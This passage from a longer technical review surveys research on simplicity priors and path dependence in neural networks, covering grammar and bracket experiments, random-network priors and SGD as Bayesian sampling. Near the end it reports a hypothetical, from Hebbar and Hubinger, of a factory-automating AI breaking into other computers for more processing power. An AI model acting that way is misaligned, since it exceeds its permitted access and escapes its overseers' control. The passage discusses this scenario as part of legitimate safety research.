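They wrote one grammar for each rule. A grammar is a set of productions, each of which replaces a category with its parts. For example, one production might replace a sentence with a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. For the hierarchical rule they used a context-free grammar, which can define a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object. For the linear rule they used a regular grammar, which builds a sentence one word at a time and tracks only its current state, so it needs separate states for a clause after the subject and the same clause after the object. They made a small and a large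 version of each grammar, and only the large versions include relative clauses.

| Version | Sentence patterns from each grammar | Patterns shared by both | Productions, hierarchical | Productions, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 18 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| Large | 180 | 120 | 38 | 63 |

The shared patterns are ambiguous data, because both rules produce them. Ahuja and colleagues scored each grammar on these patterns by multiplying its prior probability by its likelihood, or in logarithms,

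score = log P(grammar) + log P(patterns | grammar).

The prior penalizes larger grammars. A grammar with n categories starts with a probability of 2^(−n), and every production lowers it further. The likelihood is the probability that the grammar would generate the patterns when its productions have the best-fitting frequencies.

They also scored two extreme grammars. One is a list of whole sentence patterns, which amounts to memorization. The other lets any type of word follow any other. Each sum in the table is the log prior plus the log likelihood, and the highest is best.

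| Grammar | 120 patterns | 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 − 639 = −1,006 | −169 − 34 = −203 |
| Linear | −619 − 616 = −1,235 | −190 − 30 = −220 |
| List of whole patterns | −4,567 − 574 = −5,141 | −281 − 30 = −311 |
| Any word after any other | −58 − 2,297 = −2,355 | −51 − 121 = −172 |

These are natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. On the 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar scores 229 units, or 330 bits, better than the linear one. On the 12 patterns, it scores about 25 bits better than the linear one, but the grammar that ignores word order scores best.

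Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers on 50,000 sentences made from each set of patterns and tested them on sentences that only the hierarchical grammar produces. Networks trained on the 120 patterns made the main verb agree with its subject almost 100% of the time. Always using the first noun would get all the verbs right in only 33% of the sentences, and the networks did much better, so they had not simply learned that shortcut. Networks trained on the 12 patterns scored about 50%, which shows no preference for either rule. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the transformers behaved as the scores predict in both cases.

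### How far to trust the scores

The 12-pattern result is a loose match. The winning grammar has no agreement, so a network that learned it would get verbs wrong even in the training sentences. That seems unlikely after 50,000 sentences with only 12 patterns. If the scores had instead determined which of the two rules the network learned, the 25-bit lead would have favoured the hierarchical rule by about 24 million to one. Depth also changed the outcome. Two-layer networks trained on the 12 patterns scored near 0%, as the linear rule predicts, though the grammars and their scores were the same for every depth.

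The large gap on the 120 patterns partly reflects how the researchers wrote the grammars. When they used a search procedure to merge redundant categories, the hierarchical grammar's lead over the linear one shrank from 330 bits to 97. But the hierarchical grammar stayed ahead under all 49 combinations of prior settings they tried.

A more serious problem is that the scores count each pattern only once, an approach Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier had used to study how children learn grammar. The transformers saw about 417 sentences for each of the 120 patterns. The linear grammar fits the patterns slightly better, by 23 units. If every training sentence counted, that advantage would grow to about 9,600 units, far more than the hierarchical grammar's prior advantage of 252, and the list of whole patterns would have the best score. The hierarchical grammar wins only because repetitions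 don't count, and it isn't clear what in a transformer's training would correspond to ignoring them.

Two data sets also can't establish much of a correlation. Ahuja and colleagues used five seeds for each experiment, and even if all five agree, the odds in favour of their shared rule could be as low as 1.2 to 1, at 95% confidence. An average of 50% is hard to interpret because it could come from five networks each near 50% or from a mixture of networks near 0% and near 100%.

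### What the network has to predict

Which of the same two rules is simpler can depend on the training objective. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, including English and German questions. In language modelling, a network learns to predict every word of a statement and of the question that follows it, whereas in sequence-to-sequence training it reads the statement and learns to predict only the question. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", sequence-to-sequence training reduces the number of predicted symbols from 21 to 10.

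Only language modelling led to strong hierarchical results on all five tasks. On English questions, its networks averaged about 75% over five seeds, some of which reached 100%. With the other four objectives, no seed reached 100% on this task at the standard settings. The closest competing objective also trains a network to predict one word at a time, but only errors on the question count. With 12 layers, three of its five seeds reached 100%, and the average was 60%.

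This result helps explain a disagreement between earlier studies. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), by Jackson Petty and Robert Frank, used sequence-to-sequence training and concluded that transformers follow word order. Murty and colleagues, who saw transformers switch late to the hierarchical rule, used language modelling and trained for longer. Longer training alone can't explain the difference, because Ahuja and colleagues' sequence-to-sequence networks still failed after 300,000 steps. GRUs also followed the hierarchical rule for questions when trained by language modelling, but not when trained sequence-to-sequence.

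The objective matters because a simplicity prior applies to everything a network learns to predict, not just the question rule. If the objective leaves out the statements, sentence structure is less useful for prediction, and the hierarchical rule may add more complexity than it removes. Ahuja and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind but did not score grammars for the question task, because pairs of sentences require a more complicated type of grammar.

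They also found that sequence-to-sequence networks did well at changing past-tense sentences to the present, but seem to have used a third rule. The subject is always the first noun in that test, so "agree with the first noun" gives the right answers without using sentence structure. The language models' internal computations became more tree-like during training, but those of the sequence-to-sequence networks did not. The researchers could also read each word's grammatical category from a language model's last layer with 99% accuracy, but from a sequence-to-sequence network's with only 50%. Comparing the complexity of the linear and hierarchical rules would not explain the behavior of networks that follow neither.

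### Both rules in one network

Networks trained on ambiguous data can contain the components needed to follow either rule. Each attention layer of a transformer has several heads, which gather information from other words in parallel. Ahuja and colleagues took networks with 48 heads that were trained to form questions, and searched for heads to switch off without changing any weights.

At 15,000 steps, before the network had settled on a rule, it scored 30% on the questions that separate the rules. The researchers used 100 of these questions to choose heads for a subnetwork that scored 100%. They found another that scored 0% by choosing heads that fit the training data but did badly on the same 100 questions. This second subnetwork still answered every ordinary question correctly, so its behavior matched the linear rule.

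The linear subnetwork appeared after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5%. Both remained for the rest of training, even as the network's answers moved towards the hierarchical rule. To check whether the search itself could create these subnetworks, the researchers ran it on networks with random weights and found neither. When they added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they never found the linear subnetwork with any of the 128 search settings they tried. In networks with one head per layer, they found neither subnetwork.

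This coexistence is compatible with a simplicity prior over functions, because a network can compute a simple function wastefully. But it suggests how networks trained from two seeds could end up with different rules without learning very different things. If both subnetworks are present, the seed may only need to affect how strongly each one influences the final answer.

### Counting or nesting brackets

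Weight decay provides another way to examine the preference for simplicity. Theory links small weights to simple functions, so one might expect stronger decay to make the prior steeper. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) varied weight decay while training 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid.

Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an order that breaks the nesting rule, so only the counting rule accepts them. A program for the nesting rule needs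 everything a program for the counting rule needs, plus one check, so the counting rule should be slightly simpler by program length.

The researchers trained networks with every combination of three depths, two numbers of heads and three strengths of weight decay. They trained each combination 15 times, with five sets of initial weights and three orderings of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

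| Layers | No weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 runs judge test strings by their first symbol, and the rest count | All 60 runs count |
| 2 | Runs lean towards nesting, with a wide spread | Runs lean more reliably towards nesting |
| 3 | Runs vary widely | The balance shifts towards counting |

Weight decay made the runs more alike, as a steeper prior would, but it moved one- and three-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the network's settings. One-layer networks may be unable to represent nesting, in which case their agreement would reflect that limit rather than a preference for counting. This does not explain the three-layer result, because 13 of the 90 three-layer runs rejected at least 90% of the test strings, as nesting requires, while 20 rejected fewer than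 10%.

Architecture also mattered. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings, so none learned to count. Among the transformers, changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, could shift a network's rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points. Most of the networks that leaned towards nesting did so imperfectly, and only three of the 270 rejected every test string.

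### The leftover first-symbol rule

The 18 one-layer networks that classified test strings by their first symbol accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. This heuristic would get only about 75% of the training strings right, because half of the invalid ones also begin with an opening bracket. The networks were nearly perfect on such strings, so they must have classified them some other way.

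Li and colleagues suggest that the network learns the heuristic early in training and later learns to suppress it on familiar strings, but that the machinery remains and takes over on unfamiliar ones. Two observations support this account. Other one-layer networks had test scores that matched the heuristic for a time before they settled on counting. And no network trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unused machinery, still followed the heuristic at the end.

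A single short rule would also give the same answers, by accepting a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket. This rule fits all the training data and needs only one more condition than counting, so the 18 networks need not have learned a complicated function with one method for familiar strings and another for strange ones. The split of 18 to 12 slightly favours this longer rule over plain counting but is compatible with even odds. With weight decay, the split was 0 to 60. A mild preference for simplicity that weight decay strengthens could explain both results, and so could a leftover that weight decay removes.

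### Predicting a run's rule from its attention

Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow without testing it on unfamiliar strings. They looked at which symbols each head attended to at the end of an ordinary string. In some networks, a head consistently distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from positions where they did not. Among the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% later rejected more than half of the test strings, which put them closer to nesting than to counting. However, about a third of the networks that leaned towards nesting had no such head.

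Depth, width and weight decay alone predicted the rule even better than the heads did when the researchers had already seen other networks with the same settings. The researchers measured how often each method ranked a random nesting network above a random network of another kind. The rate was 95% for the settings and 85% for the heads. For held-out combinations of depth and weight decay, it was 54% for the settings, close to guessing, and 73% for the heads.

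A second experiment comes closer to isolating the seed. Li and colleagues examined 79 question-forming transformers with the same design and essentially only their seeds different. Attention heads that focused on the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences predicted which models followed the hierarchical rule, with a ranking score of 76%. Runs that give the same answers on ordinary data can therefore already have detectable internal differences.

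These heads indicate which rule a network follows more than they implement it. When the researchers made all the attention in the bracket networks uniform, networks with one type of nesting-related head became less likely to follow the nesting rule, but networks with another type became more likely to. In the question networks, disabling the heads that indicated the rule changed almost nothing. Counting such heads would therefore be a poor way to measure how complicated a rule is for a network.

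### When a near tie is a testable explanation

A defender of a simplicity prior can explain any split between seeds by saying that the two rules are almost equally complex. If the split is the only evidence for the near tie, this explanation is circular and no result could contradict it. In the bracket experiment, for example, one could call nesting simpler for two-layer networks because they tend to learn it, and call the rules nearly tied for three-layer networks because different seeds learn different rules.

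Inferring the network's description language from its behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe simulations in which learners preferred short formulas in a particular logical language, but researchers could recover that language from the learning data in well under 1% of the simulated experiments. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose measuring complexity by ease of learning instead. In their experiments, networks learned the meaning of "at least 4" faster than that of "at least 6 or at most 2", and the order of difficulty for such expressions was largely the same for LSTMs and transformers. They accept that no order can hold for all learners and all tasks, and in the middle-letter and bracket experiments, preferences did change with the architecture.

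A measure of simplicity can also be partly circular. Kharitonov and Chaabouni used prequential coding to estimate how many bits a particular network needs to encode each rule. This method reveals the rule's answers a few at a time. Before each new answer, the network trains on the ones already revealed, and the answer's code length is −log₂ of the probability that the network assigned to it. A rule that the network learns quickly therefore has a short total code, so it counts as simple partly because the network learns it easily.

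In one of their tasks, the only training example turned a row of identical symbols into a row twice as long. With ten symbols in the input, a network could learn to double the number, add ten, or always output twenty. The table shows results for LSTMs with attention, with code lengths converted to bits.

| Symbols in the example | Runs in 100 that double | Runs in 100 that add | Code length for doubling | Code length for adding |
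|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 40 | 26 | 20 |
| 15 | 83 | 15 | 6 | 29 |
| 20 | 98 | 0 | 2 | 44 |

The runs split when the code lengths were close and agreed when they were far apart, as the near-tie explanation predicts. In the first two rows, the log odds between the rules are about a tenth of the difference in bits. But this ratio is not a fair estimate of the prior's slope, because the code length partly measures the preference it is supposed to explain. The first answers are encoded using the predictions of a network that has seen only the ambiguous example. Kharitonov and Chaabouni point out that if all the answers arrived at once, the code length would only measure how well the trained network already predicted the rule.

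To avoid circularity, researchers can measure the cost of each rule on separate data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* does this with images of handwritten digits. The label can be predicted from the digit's shape, from its colour or from a small watermark, with different degrees of reliability. The researchers estimated the complexity of each cue by prequential coding on data where only that cue was useful. They then predicted which cue networks would use on the original data by choosing the one with the lowest total cost,

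total cost = complexity of the rule + number of examples × cost per example of its errors.

If a better cue takes 300 more bits to learn but saves 0.1 bits per example, networks should switch to it at about 3,000 examples. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, and the researchers suggest that networks near the switching point use both cues. When two rules are nearly tied, a network might therefore blend them, and different networks might also learn different rules.

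In an earlier experiment, Lovering, Jha and colleagues found a similar pattern, reported in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021). They trained LSTMs on sequences of ten numbers, in which the presence of the number 2 was a misleading cue that was easy to detect. When the correct cue was the presence of the number 1, its code length was about 290 bits, and the networks learned to ignore the misleading cue from a handful of counterexamples among 200,000 training examples. When the correct rule was that the first number equals the last, the code length was about 398,000 bits, and the networks kept using the misleading cue even with many counterexamples. A programmer could write either rule in one line. The larger figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because networks trained on few examples assigned high probability to wrong answers, which lengthened the code, but the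 difference is still very large.

Both experiments predict which cue a network will use, and the cues did not generally fit the data equally well. The same method could test the near-tie explanation for the question rules. Training one group of networks on data that only the linear rule fits, and another on data that only the hierarchical rule fits, would give a code length for each rule. Researchers would record these lengths before counting how seeds split on ambiguous data. The lengths would still be specific to that architecture and objective, but they would no longer be inferred from the split.

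So far, the best measurements of complexity and the clearest splits come from different tasks. Ahuja and colleagues' gap of 97 to 330 bits is for simple agreement, where the networks scored close to 100%. There is no comparable estimate for questions, where seeds disagree. A large gap there would be strong evidence against the near-tie explanation. If the gap were 97 bits and 100 runs still split evenly, the slope could be no more than about 0.006. Confirming a near tie would be much harder, because an estimate that moves by more than 200 bits when someone tidies the grammars can't show that two rules are within 2 bits of each other.

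Changing the gap by a known amount would avoid the need for such precision. In the digit task, a network that relies on watermarks has to learn what each pattern means, so every extra arbitrary pattern makes that rule longer by at least about a bit. Suppose shape and watermark both predicted the label perfectly and the seeds split evenly between them. At a slope of 1, adding ten patterns should leave only about one run in a thousand using the watermarks. If the split hardly changed, the slope would have to be shallow, however close the two rules were at the start.

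## Direct measurements of the prior, and whether training follows it

Differences in the rules that trained networks learn are only indirect evidence about the prior, because training may add its own biases. Researchers can measure the prior separately, without training. They set a network's weights at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many times. The share of draws that produce a given function estimates that function's prior probability.

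### Counting the functions of random networks

The method works best when there are few enough possible functions for some to turn up repeatedly. Valle Pérez and colleagues chose a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and a single yes-or-no output. A string of 128 zeros and ones describes its function by listing the output for each possible input. They drew up to 10^10 settings of the weights from several bell-shaped and uniform distributions, and the choice of distribution had very little effect on the result.

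When they ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts:

P(function of rank r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r).

The most frequent function then has a probability of about 1.1%, and the thousandth most frequent about 1 in 89,000. A sample of 10^10 draws is too small to measure probabilities much below 10^−10, so most of the 39 powers of ten in their estimate come from extending this curve.

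A slope of 1 looks like Zipf's law when functions are ranked by probability. Roughly 2^K functions are simpler than one of complexity K, so that function's rank is about 2^K and its probability is about 2^(−K), the inverse of its rank. Such a prior is steep but far from concentrated, so two random draws from it would give the same function only about once in 4,800 tries.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether the frequent functions were simple by compressing their strings with the Lempel-Ziv method, which exploits repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for a function, and with how easily a change in the input changed the output. The measures sometimes gave different results for individual functions, and it is still unclear which best captures regularity in the real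 world.

### An even spread over levels of complexity

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) later published the Occam's razor study in a journal as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They drew 10^8 random settings of the weights in a deeper network, which had ten layers and again seven inputs. With weights of ordinary size, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K).

They then added up the probability of all the functions at each level of complexity. The total was nearly the same at every level, because the fall in probability cancels the growth in the number of functions. If every function were equally likely, half of the total probability would be at the highest level of complexity and a quarter at the level below, assuming an ideal compressor.

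This flat distribution is more robust evidence than the slope, which depends on the units of complexity. Doubling every compressed length would halve the slope, but the levels would still have equal shares.

Mingard and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on half the inputs of each target function, and the networks still learned many different functions. The researchers call this "not surprising", because 2^64 functions fit the training data.

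The number of functions can't fully explain the variety, since a sharp prior would pick one function from 2^64 as reliably as from two. The measured slope explains it better. It takes 7 bits to name one of 128 inputs, so a function that differs from the target on only one input needs at least about 7 more bits and is at least 128 times less probable. But 64 such functions fit the training data, one for each unseen input, so together they could be up to half as probable as the target.

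Runs that differ in only one or two exceptions still follow the same rule for most purposes, so the 1,000 runs are clear evidence against a prior that selects a single function, but weaker evidence about how often runs would split between two distinct rules.

### Weakening the preference

Earlier studies could not change a network's prior much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalize. Mingard and colleagues changed the prior in networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, to their total input. Larger random weights push a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the preference for simple functions weakens. The same change has little effect on networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged.

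In the weakened network, the simplest functions were still 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Under Zipf's law, that ratio would be about 4 × 10^36 for the ordinary network. If probability falls exponentially with complexity in both, it falls roughly two-thirds as fast in the weakened network. The total probability of the functions at each level of complexity then doubles with every three bits, so most random settings of the weakened network's weights give complex functions.

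Because of this reduction in slope, the weakened networks made many more mistakes than the ordinary ones on the 64 unseen inputs when the target was simple. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. In a further test with 100 training inputs and samples of 10,000, the ordinary network found only solutions below about 70 on the complexity scale, while the weakened network's solutions were all above that level.

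The researchers saw a similar pattern with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Larger starting weights made random networks compute more complex functions, and networks trained from those weights made more mistakes on new images.

These results make a very shallow slope an unlikely explanation for disagreement between seeds. An even split across a 97-bit gap would allow a slope of at most 0.006, and a network with a slope that shallow should hardly generalize. Researchers who saw such a split would have better reason to doubt the measured gap, or to suspect that training does not follow the prior.

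The experiments don't support a much steeper slope either. Mingard and colleagues could not significantly strengthen the preference for simplicity, and they warn that too strong a preference would make complex functions hard to find.

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-input network "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues replied that nothing fundamental changes in a bigger network, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. This answers the objection about size, but a transformer that reads sentences is still very different from a network with 128 possible inputs, and its slope could be different.

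### What makes a network prefer simple functions

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found in *Neural Redshift* that the preference for simplicity differs greatly between network designs, so it may matter which network researchers measure. They gave networks random weights, evaluated each one on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways. Two of the measures are high for functions that change rapidly from point to point, and the third is Lempel-Ziv compression.

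| Change to the design | Effect on the complexity of a random network's function |
|---|---|
| ReLU or similar units | Low complexity, almost regardless of depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine or bell-shaped units | Complexity rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer | Lower |
| Layer normalization, which rescales the signal inside each layer | Removes the effect of weight size |
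| Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does | Higher |
| More units in each layer | None |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly changing functions. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs. They conclude that a preference for simplicity comes from particular components, and that researchers settled on those components partly because they work.

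Random transformers also produced low-complexity sequences, and changing their components changed how complex the sequences were. This fits the grammar and bracket experiments, where a different architecture or depth could reverse which rule the runs tended to learn. A slope measured in one network may therefore not apply to another.

Almost all the random ReLU networks had low complexity, but this shows only that they rarely compute very complex functions. Two short grammar rules would both count as simple on that scale. ReLU and tanh networks also produced visibly different patterns that the complexity measures did not distinguish, so a single number does not fully describe a network's prior.

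### Does a trained network behave like a random draw?

All these measurements describe untrained networks, so they would be weak evidence about repeated runs if training did not follow the prior. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does by comparing the probability that training ends with a given function to that function's Bayesian probability, which is the chance that a network with random weights computes the function, given that the network fits the training data.

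Their main experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits for training, each labelled only as odd or even. They identified a network's function by how it classified 100 other digits, which gives 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30. They trained the network a million times from different initial weights and counted how often each function appeared.

Drawing random weights until some fitted 10,000 images would take impossibly long. The researchers instead estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width. They again took a million samples, drawing them directly from the version of this model that fits the training data.

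The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both. For these frequent functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The trained networks averaged 1.88 mistakes on the 100 test digits, and the Bayesian samples averaged 1.61.

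The researchers also found strong correlations for other kinds of network and data, including photographs of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. They conclude that most of a network's inductive bias is present before training.

Agreement within a factor of ten is impressive when the Bayesian probabilities can vary over hundreds of powers of ten, but it's less reassuring when two rules have similar prior probabilities. If the prior favors the simpler rule by 1,000 to 1, and training makes that rule ten times less likely and its rival ten times more likely, the odds are still about 10 to 1, whereas the same shifts could easily reverse prior odds of 2 to 1.

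The data were also not ambiguous between two rules. Each digit image had its own probability of being misclassified, and errors on different images were nearly independent. The trained networks therefore differed mainly in scattered errors, like Jordan's image classifiers, whereas the BERT runs differed on whole groups of related sentences. The experiment shows that training follows the prior when networks differ in scattered errors, but it may not when they differ in the rule they learn.

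The number of functions is also small partly because the test set is small. If two runs had a 10% chance of giving identical answers on 100 images, and their errors were independent across images, the chance would be about 1% on 200 images and one in ten billion on 1,000.

### Where training departs from the prior

Changes to the training procedure had smaller but measurable effects, which the researchers call second-order. The next table shows some of these effects for the same digit task. Batch size is the number of examples the network uses in each step, and the learning rate sets the size of that step.

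| Batch size | Learning rate | Average mistakes on 100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13 |
| 128 | standard | 2.20 |
| 512 | standard | 2.67 |
| 512 | four times standard | 2.14 |

All four rows used the same architecture and training images, so the prior can't explain the differences between them. Mingard and colleagues also compared four variants of stochastic gradient descent. The variants formed two pairs, with very similar probabilities within each pair and noticeably different ones between the pairs.

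They explain the overall match geometrically. A function with a high prior probability occupies a large region of weight space, so training should reach it from more starting points. They compare this with evolution, which tends to find the molecular structures that many genetic sequences produce, simply because those structures turn up first.

The explanation works only if the regions differ enough in size to outweigh all other influences on training. The researchers tested this by giving 20% of the training images random labels, which made the Bayesian probabilities much more even. The functions that appeared in both samples still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The trained networks also made more mistakes, 13.4% against 5.8%.

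Training thus followed the prior well where the prior had a strong preference and poorly where it didn't. If this also holds for rules, seeds are most likely to split where the prior favors no rule strongly, and training may mostly determine the exact proportions of the split. This makes it hard to infer a precise complexity gap from an 80-to-20 split. It weakens the argument against a sharp prior less, because a sharp prior would strongly favor one rule and training should then follow it.

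The comparison mostly used networks as they were when they first fitted all the training data. In one variant, the researchers trained the networks for another 64 passes and still found a strong correlation. Some of the grammar networks changed rules far later than that, and this experiment doesn't cover those changes.

### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay gives training a separate reason to prefer simple functions. The theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Tiberiu Musat, makes this connection exact for one class of networks. They are transformers that apply the same layer in a loop, with weights that are all multiples of a fixed step δ. The theorem concerns the weight norm, a measure of the total size of the weights. For a function f of complexity K(f),

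smallest possible Σ|w|^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The sum runs over all the weights w, the power p can be any number that is at least 1, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. In the most economical networks, nearly all the nonzero weights have size δ, so the left side is roughly the number of nonzero weights. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need about 50,000 of them.

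The proof turns a network into a program by listing the network's nonzero weights and their positions, and it stores a program in a network through the choice of which weights are nonzero. Each position carries about log₂ K bits, which is where the logarithm comes from.

Musat shows that the global optimum of training with weight decay would compress the data almost as well as the best hypothesis under the prior 2^(−K). This holds for increasingly complex tasks, provided the decay strength suits the task. But Musat acknowledges that the theorem does not establish whether training reaches this optimum.

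The theorem also doesn't establish which of two short rules, say 100 and 110 bits long, needs smaller weights. A ratio that approaches 1 still allows large differences in bits. Even for a million-bit function, an error of 1% would be 10,000 bits.

The result also doesn't seem to carry over to random weights. Musat considered networks of growing size whose weights are independent random draws. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small weight norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network produces any output. A prior over short programs would have to give some probability to small networks that do something. Musat leaves open whether the first kind of network could favour short programs in some other way.

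This is consistent with the measurements on seven-input networks, which have no loops and a fixed size. But it means there are two separate arguments for simplicity, one about random weights and one about the smallest weights that fit, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

### Path dependence as a rival explanation

Seeds could disagree even if the prior strongly favoured one rule, because training might reach another rule first and stay there. In their 2022 post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They describe the extremes of high and low path dependence and say they are mostly agnostic about which is closer to the truth.

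With maximum path dependence, the outcome depends on what a network learns early. Suppose it first learns a word-order cue that answers nearly every training question. The remaining errors are then too small to push the weights towards a rule based on sentence structure, even if that rule would answer all the questions more simply. Because early circuits survive to the end of training, one can predict the result only by following the order in which the network learns things, not by measuring the simplicity of the finished network.

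With minimum path dependence, training runs reach the same outcome regardless of the order in which they form circuits, because better circuits replace worse early ones late in training. Researchers could then predict the outcome from a prior and the data alone.

Variation between seeds is the first of eight properties that Hebbar and Hubinger list as signs of path dependence. The others include whether runs fall into distinct clusters, whether a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and whether small early interventions have lasting effects. They suspect that these properties are correlated but stress that they have not shown this.

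The grammar networks in the experiment by Qin and colleagues are a reason for doubt. Every plotted run first followed the linear rule, and the seeds separated only later. Their final behaviour varied between runs, as path dependence would suggest, but the early behaviour did not last. The BERT runs fit path dependence better, since they seemed to stay trapped in their basins.

### When the seeds agree anyway

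In the comments on the post, one reader offered to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training results are so repeatable. Another disagreed and described a small network with 500 units per layer that learns to separate two groups of points. Training it with a penalty on large weights gives a different boundary from training it without one. If the penalty applies only for the first 100 steps or so, the network ends with a third boundary, which lasts for at least 5,000 more steps.

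The second reader then argued more generally that an outcome too rare to find by sampling seeds might still be easy to produce on purpose. If all but one in 10^15 random starting points lead to the same outcome, no feasible number of seeds would reveal the exception. But a researcher who wanted the rare outcome would need only about 50 bits of influence over the training, since 2^50 is about 10^15, and a simple change in the first hundred steps might be enough.

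The first reader agreed that this was probably possible but would not call it path dependence, since the path makes no difference under ordinary training. They disagreed mainly about the word. Repeated runs with different seeds show what a given procedure does by default, but not how easily someone could steer it to a different result. So agreement between seeds is evidence for a strong preference in that procedure but does not rule out path dependence in the wider sense.

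A third reader, citing the 100 BERT runs, suggested that path dependence might be low for a model's loss and moderate to high for its specific behaviours. This matches most of the evidence from repeated runs, where ordinary scores vary much less than answers to unfamiliar questions.

### Telling a weak preference from path dependence

A split between seeds could mean that the prior gives both rules substantial probability, or that training depends on its path. Some observations that seem to favour path dependence can't distinguish the two. Suppose two-thirds of starting points lead to rule A and one-third to rule B, and the prior also favours A by 2 to 1. A researcher could then predict each run's rule from its initial weights, and every run might stay in its own basin throughout. Across many seeds, the rules would still be distributed like random draws from the prior.

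Other observations would separate the explanations.

| Test | Expected if runs sample a weak prior | Expected if the path matters |
|---|---|---|
| Compare trained networks with random networks that fit the same data | Both split between the rules in about the same proportions | The proportions can differ widely |
| Change the training briefly at the start, then change it back | The effect on the split fades | The effect can last |
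| Make one rule quicker to learn without making it simpler | Little change | More runs learn that rule |
| Make one rule longer by a known number of bits | The log odds change in proportion | The change need not follow the number of bits |

The first test is the most direct and is feasible for small tasks. If random weights fit a small ambiguous data set once in a million draws, 10^8 draws would give about 100 networks that fit it. Researchers could count how many of these follow each rule and compare the split with that of 100 trained networks. The grammar and bracket experiments recorded the split only for trained networks.

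The second test provides some indirect evidence. When Juneja and colleagues trained the final layer first, the BERT runs no longer fell into two clusters. Changing how training began therefore changed the outcome, which favours path dependence for BERT, although the clusters may have disappeared only because the runs shared a starting point in the second stage.

The third test may be hard to do, because rules that a network learns quickly often have short codes by the measures that suit the network. The parity experiments suggest one approach. Programs for checking groups of four and groups of six are almost the same length, but networks need very different amounts of training to learn the two rules.

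Both explanations can also be partly true. The experiment with random labels suggests that the details of training matter most when the prior has no strong preference. A near tie in the prior would then allow runs to learn different rules, and path dependence would determine which rule each run learned.

### Predicting what a model will want

Hebbar and Hubinger care about this distinction because of what it implies for future AI systems. They imagine training a system to automate a factory until it can take actions that never came up in training, such as breaking into other computers to get more processing power. Many goals could fit its behaviour in the factory. The goal it pursued outside the factory would depend on how training had selected among them, much as a network's answer to an unfamiliar question depends on the rule it learned.

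If path dependence is high, a system's goals may stay roughly the same once they have formed. Researchers could then examine the system halfway through training, while it is still simple enough to understand, and expect their findings to hold later. They could also correct a bad goal early. But two companies training in nearly the same way might produce systems with different goals, so one company's safety results would not necessarily apply to the other's system.

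If path dependence is low, a late reorganization of the network could make the halfway check useless. But the outcome would be more consistent from one company to the next, and researchers could try to predict it by asking which goal the prior favours. They might also choose a training method with a safer prior, such as one that penalizes long computations. Hebbar and Hubinger think this would be nearly impossible with high path dependence, because some solutions would be so much easier for training to find than others.

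One reader expected the path dependence that matters for safety to come mainly from training in which a model's behaviour affects its later data, as in reinforcement learning. An early difference between two runs would then give them different examples to learn from, which could widen the difference. Comparisons of seeds on a fixed data set exclude this feedback, so they may understate how far models trained this way could diverge.

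## Different circuits for the same arithmetic task

Two networks can give the same answer to every possible input but compute it differently. In the grammar and bracket experiments, internal differences between runs mattered because they came with different answers to unfamiliar inputs. Some arithmetic tasks have no unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 58 has only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all.

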